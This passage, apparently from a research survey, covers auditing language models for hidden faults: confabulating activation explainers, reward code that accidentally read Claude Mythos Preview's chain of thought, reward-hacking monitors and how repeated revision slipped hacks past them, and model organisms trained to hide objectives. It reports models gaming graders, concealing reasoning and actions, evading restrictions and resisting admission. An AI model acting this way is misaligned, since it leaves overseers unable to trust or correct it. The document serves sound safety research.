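Such data would make a model sensitive to small clues. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 English prompts have Russian responses, and that a certain clumsy phrase occurs in 15 of those 20 and in 15 of the other 99,980. Prompts with the phrase would then have Russian responses half the time, compared with 1 in 5,000 for English prompts overall. A model that learned this pattern would be drawing a sound inference from its examples. The fault is outer misalignment because the model learned to imitate data that were wrong.

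The evidence is fairly strong because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of mistake before they found it. But neither the paper nor Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes retraining the model without the faulty examples. The shorter account says the data caused the behaviour, while the paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis.

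Training records also explained a second oddity in the same model. Anthropic noticed during training that Claude sometimes worked out one answer and repeatedly wrote another. In one geometry problem it kept calculating 24 and writing 48, and at one point blamed a demon. The records showed that the answer key was wrong and that training had rewarded 48. Inspecting the model helped explain this behaviour too. The tool's description at a token in the problem statement included the words "the standard answer is 48", and an attribution graph traced the final answer to a feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. This suggested that Claude had memorised the answer rather than made an arithmetic mistake.

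### Explanations that invent details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, one named a specific chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Claims about broad themes are more often right than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

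Tests on open models gave worse results. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the descriptions into separate claims and check each against the source text. For four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

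The descriptions still contained useful information. A language model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic's researchers reported a flat rate for Claude.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. For example, if the verbaliser always invents a few similar names when a text reveals somebody's real name, the reconstructor can learn what those names indicate. Lek and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which autoencoders with different starting descriptions reconstructed activations about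 equally well, though their claims differed in plausibility.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows it to east or west gets no reward on average, because those two directions cancel out and the reconstructor's best guess is no closer than it was without the description. Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In three open models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

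Checking claims against the text also has a limit, as the Russian case shows. The first few words of the late-night message didn't indicate that the user spoke Russian, so a checker would have marked that claim as unsupported, even though it led to the explanation for the Russian replies. A description of what a model has inferred will often go beyond the text. When it does, only separate evidence, such as the champagne test or the faulty examples, can distinguish a real inference from an invented one.

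### What each route could have missed

OpenAI's method required the saved outputs, the score from each reward signal and a word to search for, but not access to activations. An inspector with only GPT-5.4's weights might have found features for creatures or playful language, but could not have told which of OpenAI's reward signals had favoured them.

Comparing rewards would probably not have solved the Russian case, because the fault was in examples that the model imitated. The method also needs outputs that differ, so it would not have worked if every answer to a task had contained a goblin. And a habit of tone or structure has no single word that an auditor can count.

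Anthropic might have found its faulty examples without looking inside the model. A program that identifies languages could have listed every fine-tuning example with an English prompt and a response in another language. Many of those would have been legitimate, such as requests for translation, and the list would not have shown which prompts were translations. The activations narrowed the search by suggesting that the model was reacting to signs of a hidden first language.

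That route could have failed in other ways. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers could miss a clue in a part they skipped or at a layer they did not study, and the verbaliser may be unable to put some information into words. The method has helped auditors find faults that researchers had planted in a model, but here the descriptions alone could not have established where the habit came from. Without the fine-tuning data, Anthropic would have had only a plausible guess about translated prompts.

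### Habits that nobody finds odd

Both investigations also depended on somebody noticing the odd habit. A reply in the wrong language is hard to miss, and a goblin in a coding answer is memorable. Even so, the first count of goblins showed a 175% rise but did not lead OpenAI to the cause. If the reward had favoured a common word such as "robust", users would probably have complained less and staff might never have counted it.

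Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression only weakly connected to what the situation calls for. Counting words is not enough to identify one, since a subject may require repeating a technical term. An auditor also needs a baseline of writing with a similar purpose and audience. Their review found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

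Some effects show up only when someone compares many answers. Wu and colleagues describe a study of more than 880,000 texts in which rewriting by language models reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, though each rewritten text might look normal on its own. They also report an experiment in which researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, while their scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Like the Nerdy reward, this training was meant to change the models' manner but had other effects too.

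Developers can look for new habits in a model before any user reports them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared versions of the model from different points in training and listed the sparse autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. One feature, for spiritual and metaphysical content, had become much more active across a broad range of tests. Somebody still has to decide whether each change is a fault, and the features do not show what caused it.

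Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. This review found the cases in which the model calculated one answer and wrote another. It would be less likely to catch a habit that Sonnet 4.5 shared, since Sonnet 4.5 might not rate it as surprising. Summaries also leave out most of the original wording, so they might have omitted a stray mention of a goblin.

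## Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

People noticed the goblins and the Russian replies because both appeared in ordinary answers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a training error that had no visible symptom. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, the code that calculated the reward could read the model's chain of thought. Anthropic had not intended this, and it does not know what effect the error had.

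### The error and earlier ones

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) traces the exposure to a technical error in environments for office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Something similar had happened with earlier models. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in a risk report on Claude Opus 4 that its training had probably discouraged that model and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against this at the time. Staff had also misunderstood one another about the practice, and the misunderstanding became clear only when METR, an outside evaluator, asked about it.

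Anthropic moved away from the practice with its next models. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought (CoT). The next Opus model had two errors, one of which it shared with Mythos Preview. The other, which came earlier, exposed the reasoning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

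### Why developers keep the reasoning out of the score

A model's chain of thought can show developers misbehaviour that does not appear in its final answer. In March 2025 OpenAI described a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning along with its actions and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the agent found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its environments, and staff noticed both.

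Scoring the reasoning can remove this advantage. Suppose a model has to complete a spreadsheet, can't find some of the figures and makes them up. In one attempt its chain of thought mentions that it is inventing them, and in another it doesn't. If the score depends only on the spreadsheet and nobody notices the invented figures, both attempts might get 0.9. Training then encourages the cheating, but doesn't favour hiding it. A grader that can read the reasoning might give 0.2 to the attempt that mentions the invention and 0.9 to the one that doesn't. Training would then make hidden cheating more common relative to cheating the model mentions, and a monitor reading the chain of thought would find less evidence of it.

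Whether this happened to Mythos Preview depends on what the scoring code did with the text. On the forum version of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one commenter argued that the exposure should have had no effect, because the score on tasks like these depends on whether the model finished the job. Another replied that reward models often also apply the developer's general guidelines, so they would give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat.

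Anthropic's account partly supports the reply. In some cases the exposed text reached reward models, which Anthropic says would have put some pressure on the reasoning. A program that only compares a number with an answer key would not have put pressure on it. Anthropic does not say how much of the 8% involved each kind of grader.

### Why the finished model cannot settle the matter

There is no model trained identically to Mythos Preview but without the error, so the error's effect cannot be measured by direct comparison. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are poor substitutes because the same error affected them. Older models differ from Mythos Preview in many other ways.

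Reading a model's reasoning doesn't by itself show how often the model misbehaves. The share of episodes in which it admits to misbehaving is the share in which it misbehaves, multiplied by how often it admits it. A model that misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes and always admits it will produce as many admissions as one that misbehaves in 1% of episodes and admits it a tenth of the time. Unless the misbehaviour is detected in some other way, counting admissions can't distinguish the two models.

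Anthropic has some indirect evidence about the effects of this exposure. When it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, performance did not suffer, so the model was not relying on a hidden code in its wording. That test doesn't detect anything the model left out of its reasoning. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. With long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs, while the success rate for earlier models was roughly zero. The difference might be an effect of the exposure, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general. It did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

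Activations can reveal some reasoning that a model leaves out of its chain of thought. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a small number of training episodes in which the activations showed reasoning about how a grader would score the work, while the chain of thought contained none. In one case the hidden reasoning was about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. An inspector could call that reasoning a fault without seeing any training records.

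If Mythos Preview's reasoning leaves something out, this error may not be the cause. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning, with or without an error like this one. Mythos Preview also learned early in training from older Claude models' transcripts, some of which were selected by filters that could read the chain of thought. Those older models had learned from still older ones, going back to models that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

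Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the final answer, which training does score. Redwood Research thinks the main cause may instead be that habits learned there carry over to the chain of thought. The omissions in Mythos Preview could come from any of these causes.

Training with and without the error would presumably produce different weights, so the same-weights test does not strictly apply here. Detecting the error from the weights is still difficult because an inspector has only one of the two models, and nobody knows what the other would have looked like.

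### A similar error at OpenAI

A Redwood Research post praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake of letting reward code read the model's reasoning. OpenAI then built a system to detect this mistake automatically, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader, a language model that scored outputs, was used on at most about 1.5% of the training attempts.

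OpenAI had evidence beyond the finished model. It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a score for how well a reader can monitor the model through its reasoning, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* measures with 13 evaluations. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

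Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the concern the error had raised. Seeing the reasoning could still have had a small effect. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts anyway, so the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect, which might still matter in a very large training run.

Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts. If the grader lowers the score for only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the overall monitoring score would hardly change. Redwood tentatively puts the chance that training suppressed this kind of evidence at about 3%. In OpenAI's further experiments, most of which exposed more samples to the grader than the real error had, the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI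 measured did not change. Redwood notes that rare admissions could be more sensitive to this exposure than those properties are.

### Sampling what the scoring code receives

Redwood mainly criticized Anthropic for not reworking its process after the first error in Opus 4.6. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It speculates that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

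Redwood acknowledges that protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority because Anthropic did not rely much on it in its safety case. Redwood also does not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and it thanks the company for reporting them. It worries more that similar mistakes will make safety tests misleading once models are more dangerous and AI does more of the development work.

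Engineers often examine a reward because something has visibly gone wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide based on small training runs, advises checking the reward's components and auditing the model's behaviour when reward rises but test results fall. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy dropped. Reward code that can read the model's reasoning may not lower any test result, so developers have to check for that access even when nothing looks wrong.

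Redwood proposes reading 100 random samples of the exact input that the scoring code or reward model receives. If a share p of episodes has the fault, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The error in Mythos Preview exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward code. Someone who checked 100 at random would expect to find about eight exposed, and would have about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92^100) of finding at least one. Detecting a rarer error as reliably would require reading far more of them.

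| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1% | about 30,000 |

The earlier Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes, so even 30,000 samples might not have been enough to find it. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the auditing on influential parts of training, such as the end, which can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a fault affects 1% of episodes in the last hundredth of a run and none before that. It affects only 1 in 10,000 episodes overall, but 299 samples from the last hundredth give a 95% chance of finding it. Taking at least one sample from every environment also helps, because it will catch a fault that affects all of an environment's episodes, however rarely training uses that environment.

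These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault. Someone who believes the scoring code is supposed to receive the whole transcript could read all 30,000 samples and report nothing, so Redwood says the auditor must know that the code should not receive the model's reasoning. Developers also may not have a representative sample of environments until they have trained a model on them, so an audit may come too late to protect that model. Even so, an audit after the 4.6 models could have protected Mythos Preview.

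### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposes an automated check that can be run on many episodes. A program changes only the chain of thought in a finished episode, then scores the episode again. If the scoring code ignores the reasoning, the score should stay the same.

Language models that act as graders may score the same input differently each time, so the program needs to score each version repeatedly and compare the averages. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of σ and the program scores each version n times, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

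σ × √(2 / n)

If σ is half a point on a ten-point scale, 200 scores for each version give a standard error of 0.05 points for the difference between them. A real shift of 0.1 points would be twice that standard error, but detecting a shift of 0.01 points equally well would take 100 times as many scores. A developer can pool results from many episodes, but ruling out very small effects, like those that worried Redwood in OpenAI's case, still requires a large number of scores.

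Replacing one ordinary chain of thought with another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader penalizes admissions of cheating. A better test would add such an admission to the chain of thought in some episodes and remove it in others. This would also show which of the two forum readers was right about a particular environment.

A changed score is good evidence that the reasoning influences the reward, but an unchanged score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the scoring code may still have access to the reasoning and react to something the test did not include. Reading the scoring code's inputs detects that access directly, so the two checks work well together.

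### What post-training data can reveal

Besides the scoring code, developers can examine post-training data, meaning the examples and episodes they use after pretraining. Anthropic divides the possible sources of misalignment by whether this data would show signs of them.

| Kind of misalignment | How it arises | Detectable in post-training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training rewards a bad behaviour, such as rigging a program to pass its tests, and the model repeats it in use | Yes |
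| Emergent | Training rewards one bad behaviour, and the model develops different ones elsewhere | Yes |
| Pretraining | The model learns a bad behaviour in pretraining, and later training fails to suppress it; Anthropic believes this is why Claude models resorted to blackmail | No |
| Proxy | Each example looks harmless, but an unbalanced collection teaches the wrong lesson, such as refusing too many requests | No |
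| Deceptive | The model reasons in ways nobody can detect, and deliberately behaves well during training | No |

The proxy kind can sometimes be detected, as one of Anthropic's own cases shows. A model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff found that certain features of a prompt's style triggered the refusals, and traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets about safety. They corrected the imbalance without adding any examples about AI safety research. They found it by comparing whole datasets, and probably would have missed it if they had read the examples one at a time.

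Exposed reasoning does not fit neatly into the table. Every episode might look harmless, and the only clear sign of the fault might be in the scoring code. If the exposure taught a model to leave things out of its reasoning, it would also make deceptive failures harder to find.

Anthropic expects pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe, because it sees no reason for either to produce a consistent, strategic goal. It also thinks the most worrying kinds would leave at least some signs in the data at current capability levels, though probably not in every case.

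### Reviewing environments and monitoring episodes

Before training, Anthropic reviews its environments for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, and for prompts that ask for one thing while the reward favours another. Staff found and fixed numerous problems this way, but they did not find every problem in time. Anthropic has not measured how effective the review is.

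A separate review assessed whether any environments might encourage a model to seek power. Each was scored on whether it rewarded goals extending beyond the immediate task into the wider world, and whether gaining resources or influence would help the model score well. No environment scored highly, and staff found nothing worrying when they read the highest-scoring ones themselves. These reviews covered the behaviour that environments reward, not whether their scoring code has access to the chain of thought.

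During training, automated monitors check the episodes for problems that the review missed. Anthropic tested a key component of this system on realistic examples of known reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough for staff to treat them as severe. It also reliably detected several datasets that researchers had already linked to emergent misalignment. Because Anthropic chose which hacks to test, the 90% doesn't measure what share of all the hacks in training the component catches.

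The hacks that the monitor missed resembled ordinary work or mistakes. One looked like inefficient use of a tool. In others, the model did only the part of a task that would count toward the score, or gave a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader to accept it. The monitor also did not flag a hack that the prompt had described as permissible. Anthropic sometimes uses such prompts so that a model that exploits a flaw in training is less likely to learn to misbehave in general.

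Anthropic does not use the monitors' verdicts as a reward, since a model trained to satisfy a monitor might learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better. When Anthropic had a model rewrite the hacks once to disguise them, the monitor still caught every hack tested. When the model could revise repeatedly with feedback from the monitor, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh, because training gives the model no such feedback.

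In a broader review, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated them for surprising or worrying behaviour. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions on internet access in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The review could therefore find behaviour as rare as 1 in 10,000 episodes. An automated review of scoring inputs on the same scale would probably have found even the smaller Opus 4.6 error, if someone had specified what to look for.

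Finding a behaviour in training does not show how it will carry over to real use. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless steps to finish tasks, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking during training but did not know how serious the problem was when it first let staff use the model widely. It now attributes the behaviour mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data.

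After the disclosure in April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports that technical errors had again exposed the chain of thought to the reward code, in a small fraction of episodes. The model reasoned about graders more often than earlier models did, and increasingly so during training, but this reasoning did not always appear in the text. The reasoning that did appear was denser and harder to interpret than before.

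## Models trained to hide an objective, and what auditors recovered from them

Mythos Preview is a poor test of inspection methods because nobody knows how the exposed reasoning affected it. Researchers need models with known faults, so they train the faults in deliberately. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. In the harder test cases, they also train the model to hide its fault.

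### The auditing game

The best-known example comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), where the model's hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 first learned from invented documents about a nonexistent research paper. In these documents, a University of Oxford group had found 52 biases that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

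The other five biases served as a test. The model tended to act on them too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. This suggests it had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model, knowing nothing about its training or its objective. The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and could search its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The training data included the invented documents, so a team that searched for the right words could read about the biases there. Finding the objective that way would not show that anyone can recover it from the weights.

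### AI agents replay the game

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Within a single run, the agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may not hold for other models.

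Interpretability and data search were both key to winning, but they may have overlapped more than it seems. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the autoencoder trained on the invented documents was essentially a complicated way of searching for incriminating ones.

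They therefore ran a version of the game without the training data. Their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into sentences, was trained only on general text, and some of the auditing agents could use only this tool and conversation with the model. These agents could still identify the cause of the model's behaviour, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea connecting the chocolate to the other biases.

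This is good evidence that an auditor can sometimes read a hidden objective from a model without its records. But the task was easier than a real audit because the researchers applied their tool to a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

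More importantly, the invented documents had taught the model a description of its own fault. To win, an agent had to show that the model's knowledge included these biases as a documented phenomenon. GPT-5.4 was presumably not trained on any document stating that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, so a similar search of its activations might have turned up many goblins without revealing why they were there.

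Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all the records. The second group seemed to expect the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there.

### Subtracting the original model

Another way to recover what a model learned is to compare it with the model it was made from. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

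1. The researchers run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, they record the activations h from the middle layer of each model and subtract: δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original.
3. They average δ over all the samples, separately for each of the five positions.
4. They translate the averages into related words. They also add an amplified average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions.

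Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same amount c, plus an amount that varies at random from text to text. Averaging the shifts over 10,000 texts leaves c unchanged but shrinks the random part by a factor of about √10,000 = 100. The average therefore captures what the fine-tuned model now represents regardless of the text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers amplified its average shift and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply brought up cat-themed coffee.

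The method was tested on 33 model organisms. An AI agent with the method's results and up to five interactions with the models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 interactions. Details were harder to recover. On a five-point scale, where 2 meant naming the broad subject, the agent with the results scored at least 4 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

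The researchers suspect the shift is a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the shift, the fine-tuned models predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two of the three models they examined predicted ordinary text better.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the method would be much less promising for a fault like ChatGPT's flattery, which developed during training on a wide range of conversations. The method also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

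### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A method that works on one model organism may fail on another, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They chose 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, subtly promoting themselves, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

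An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus activations steered toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
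| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

Each of the last three tools uses a second language model to generate many varied prompts, and none reads activations. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these techniques were no better than conversation alone.

Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On those models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. For models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points compared with conversation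 alone.

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, which the agent detected in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. Another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped detect this behaviour, but having the model write the user's next message did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

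A low score can also reflect the auditor's limitations. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a fairly direct clue, but the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of their tools.

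### How well planted faults represent natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Minder and colleagues likewise think the traces they found are artificially strong. A tool that succeeds on such models might fail on models whose faults arose naturally.

Careless training can also damage a model and make a good tool look bad. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that had learned the same false facts about baking cakes and stated them equally often. One still chatted normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which reads likely words out of a model's intermediate layers, found words about the planted facts more often in the model that chatted normally. Across 19 model organisms, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with the models'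 scores on a test of general knowledge.

The proposed remedies are partly in conflict. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, having found that it can make a model's conversation and reasoning worse. They prefer to blend the finished weights with the original ones:

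W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_faulty

At q = 1 the model keeps its full fault, and at q = 0 it has none. The experimenter looks for a value in between that keeps the fault and does little other damage.

Models sometimes hardly show the fault planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model did. Only seven passed. AuditBench's main results come from a different base model, so the screening does not overturn them. But an auditor with a good tool may still miss a behaviour because it seldom occurs.

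### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Even with better model organisms, there would still be a theoretical limit on what behaviour can reveal about an agent's objective. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

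Less trivial rewards can be indistinguishable too. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching an exit. A second reward also pays 2 points for entering a corridor and takes them back when the agent leaves. Every route to the exit still earns 10 points, so a perfect planner can behave identically under both rewards. In general, if Φ(s) is any number attached to situation s, adding

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

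to the reward for each step from s to s′ changes the total only by the difference between the final and initial values of Φ. Here Φ is 2 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable given various kinds of evidence, including optimal behaviour and comparisons between options.

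These examples assume that the agent plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is the method that turns the reward into actions. Suppose an agent always picks A when it can choose between A, B and C. At least three explanations fit:

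| Explanation | Values of A, B and C | How the agent chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It perfectly maximises R | 3, 1, 0 | Highest value | A |
| It perfectly minimises −R | −3, −1, 0 | Lowest value | A |
| It has no preferences | 0, 0, 0 | A fixed habit of picking A | A |

An agent that picks the option with the highest R and an agent that picks the option with the lowest −R will make the same choice from any set of options, so more tests of their behaviour cannot tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations of behaviour can be about as simple as the sensible one, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help much either.

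The difference matters to a developer who wants to correct the agent's mistakes. If the agent's objective is R, it is already choosing well, but if its objective is −R, it is choosing as badly as possible, and fixing its planning would make it pick C.

### What access to internals adds

An inspector who has the weights can rule out some of these explanations. For example, if the network computes a number for each option, and artificially raising B's number makes the agent pick B, then the agent does not have a fixed habit of picking A.

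Distinguishing the first two explanations is harder. A network that stores 3, 1 and 0 and picks the highest makes the same choices as one that stores −3, −1 and 0 and picks the lowest. The inspector can see which design the network uses, but can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether the stored numbers represent benefits or costs. To find out, the inspector has to connect the numbers to something whose meaning is already known.

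An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that written descriptions of a model's activations can sometimes provide that connection. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations, using the method that had changed the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and odd answers became more common. A model trying to minimise its reward should have given fewer odd answers. The result is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

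A model may also have no single objective to find. In the CoinRun agent, the critic had learned to value the end wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An inspector could describe both parts correctly and still be unable to say what the agent as a whole was pursuing.

As with the hospital algorithm, an inspector who recovers a model's objective exactly must still compare it with the intended one, which the weights might not contain. AuditBench avoids this problem because it defined in advance which behaviours count as faults. One of its models always flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", and another withholds information from users who might harm animals. Some developers would want a model to do these things, and their model could have exactly the same weights.

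### Reading the model as a witness

A capable language model may contain the information about its developers' intentions that an inspector needs to judge its behaviour. It has learned a great deal about what people want, and probably what its developers have published about their intentions. The inspector could ask the model whether its developers would approve of a behaviour, or look for the answer in its activations.

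*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports an encouraging result from a version of the auditing game's model rebuilt using Llama 3.3 70B. Before the model was trained to hide its objective, a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. The model blamed biases in reward models and added that these biases "do not reflect actual human preferences".

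After the concealment training, the rebuilt model answered the same question with a bland reply about making information accessible. It almost never admitted its secret, even when the questioner already knew it. Marks and colleagues had got past their own model's concealment in two ways. Having it write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model.

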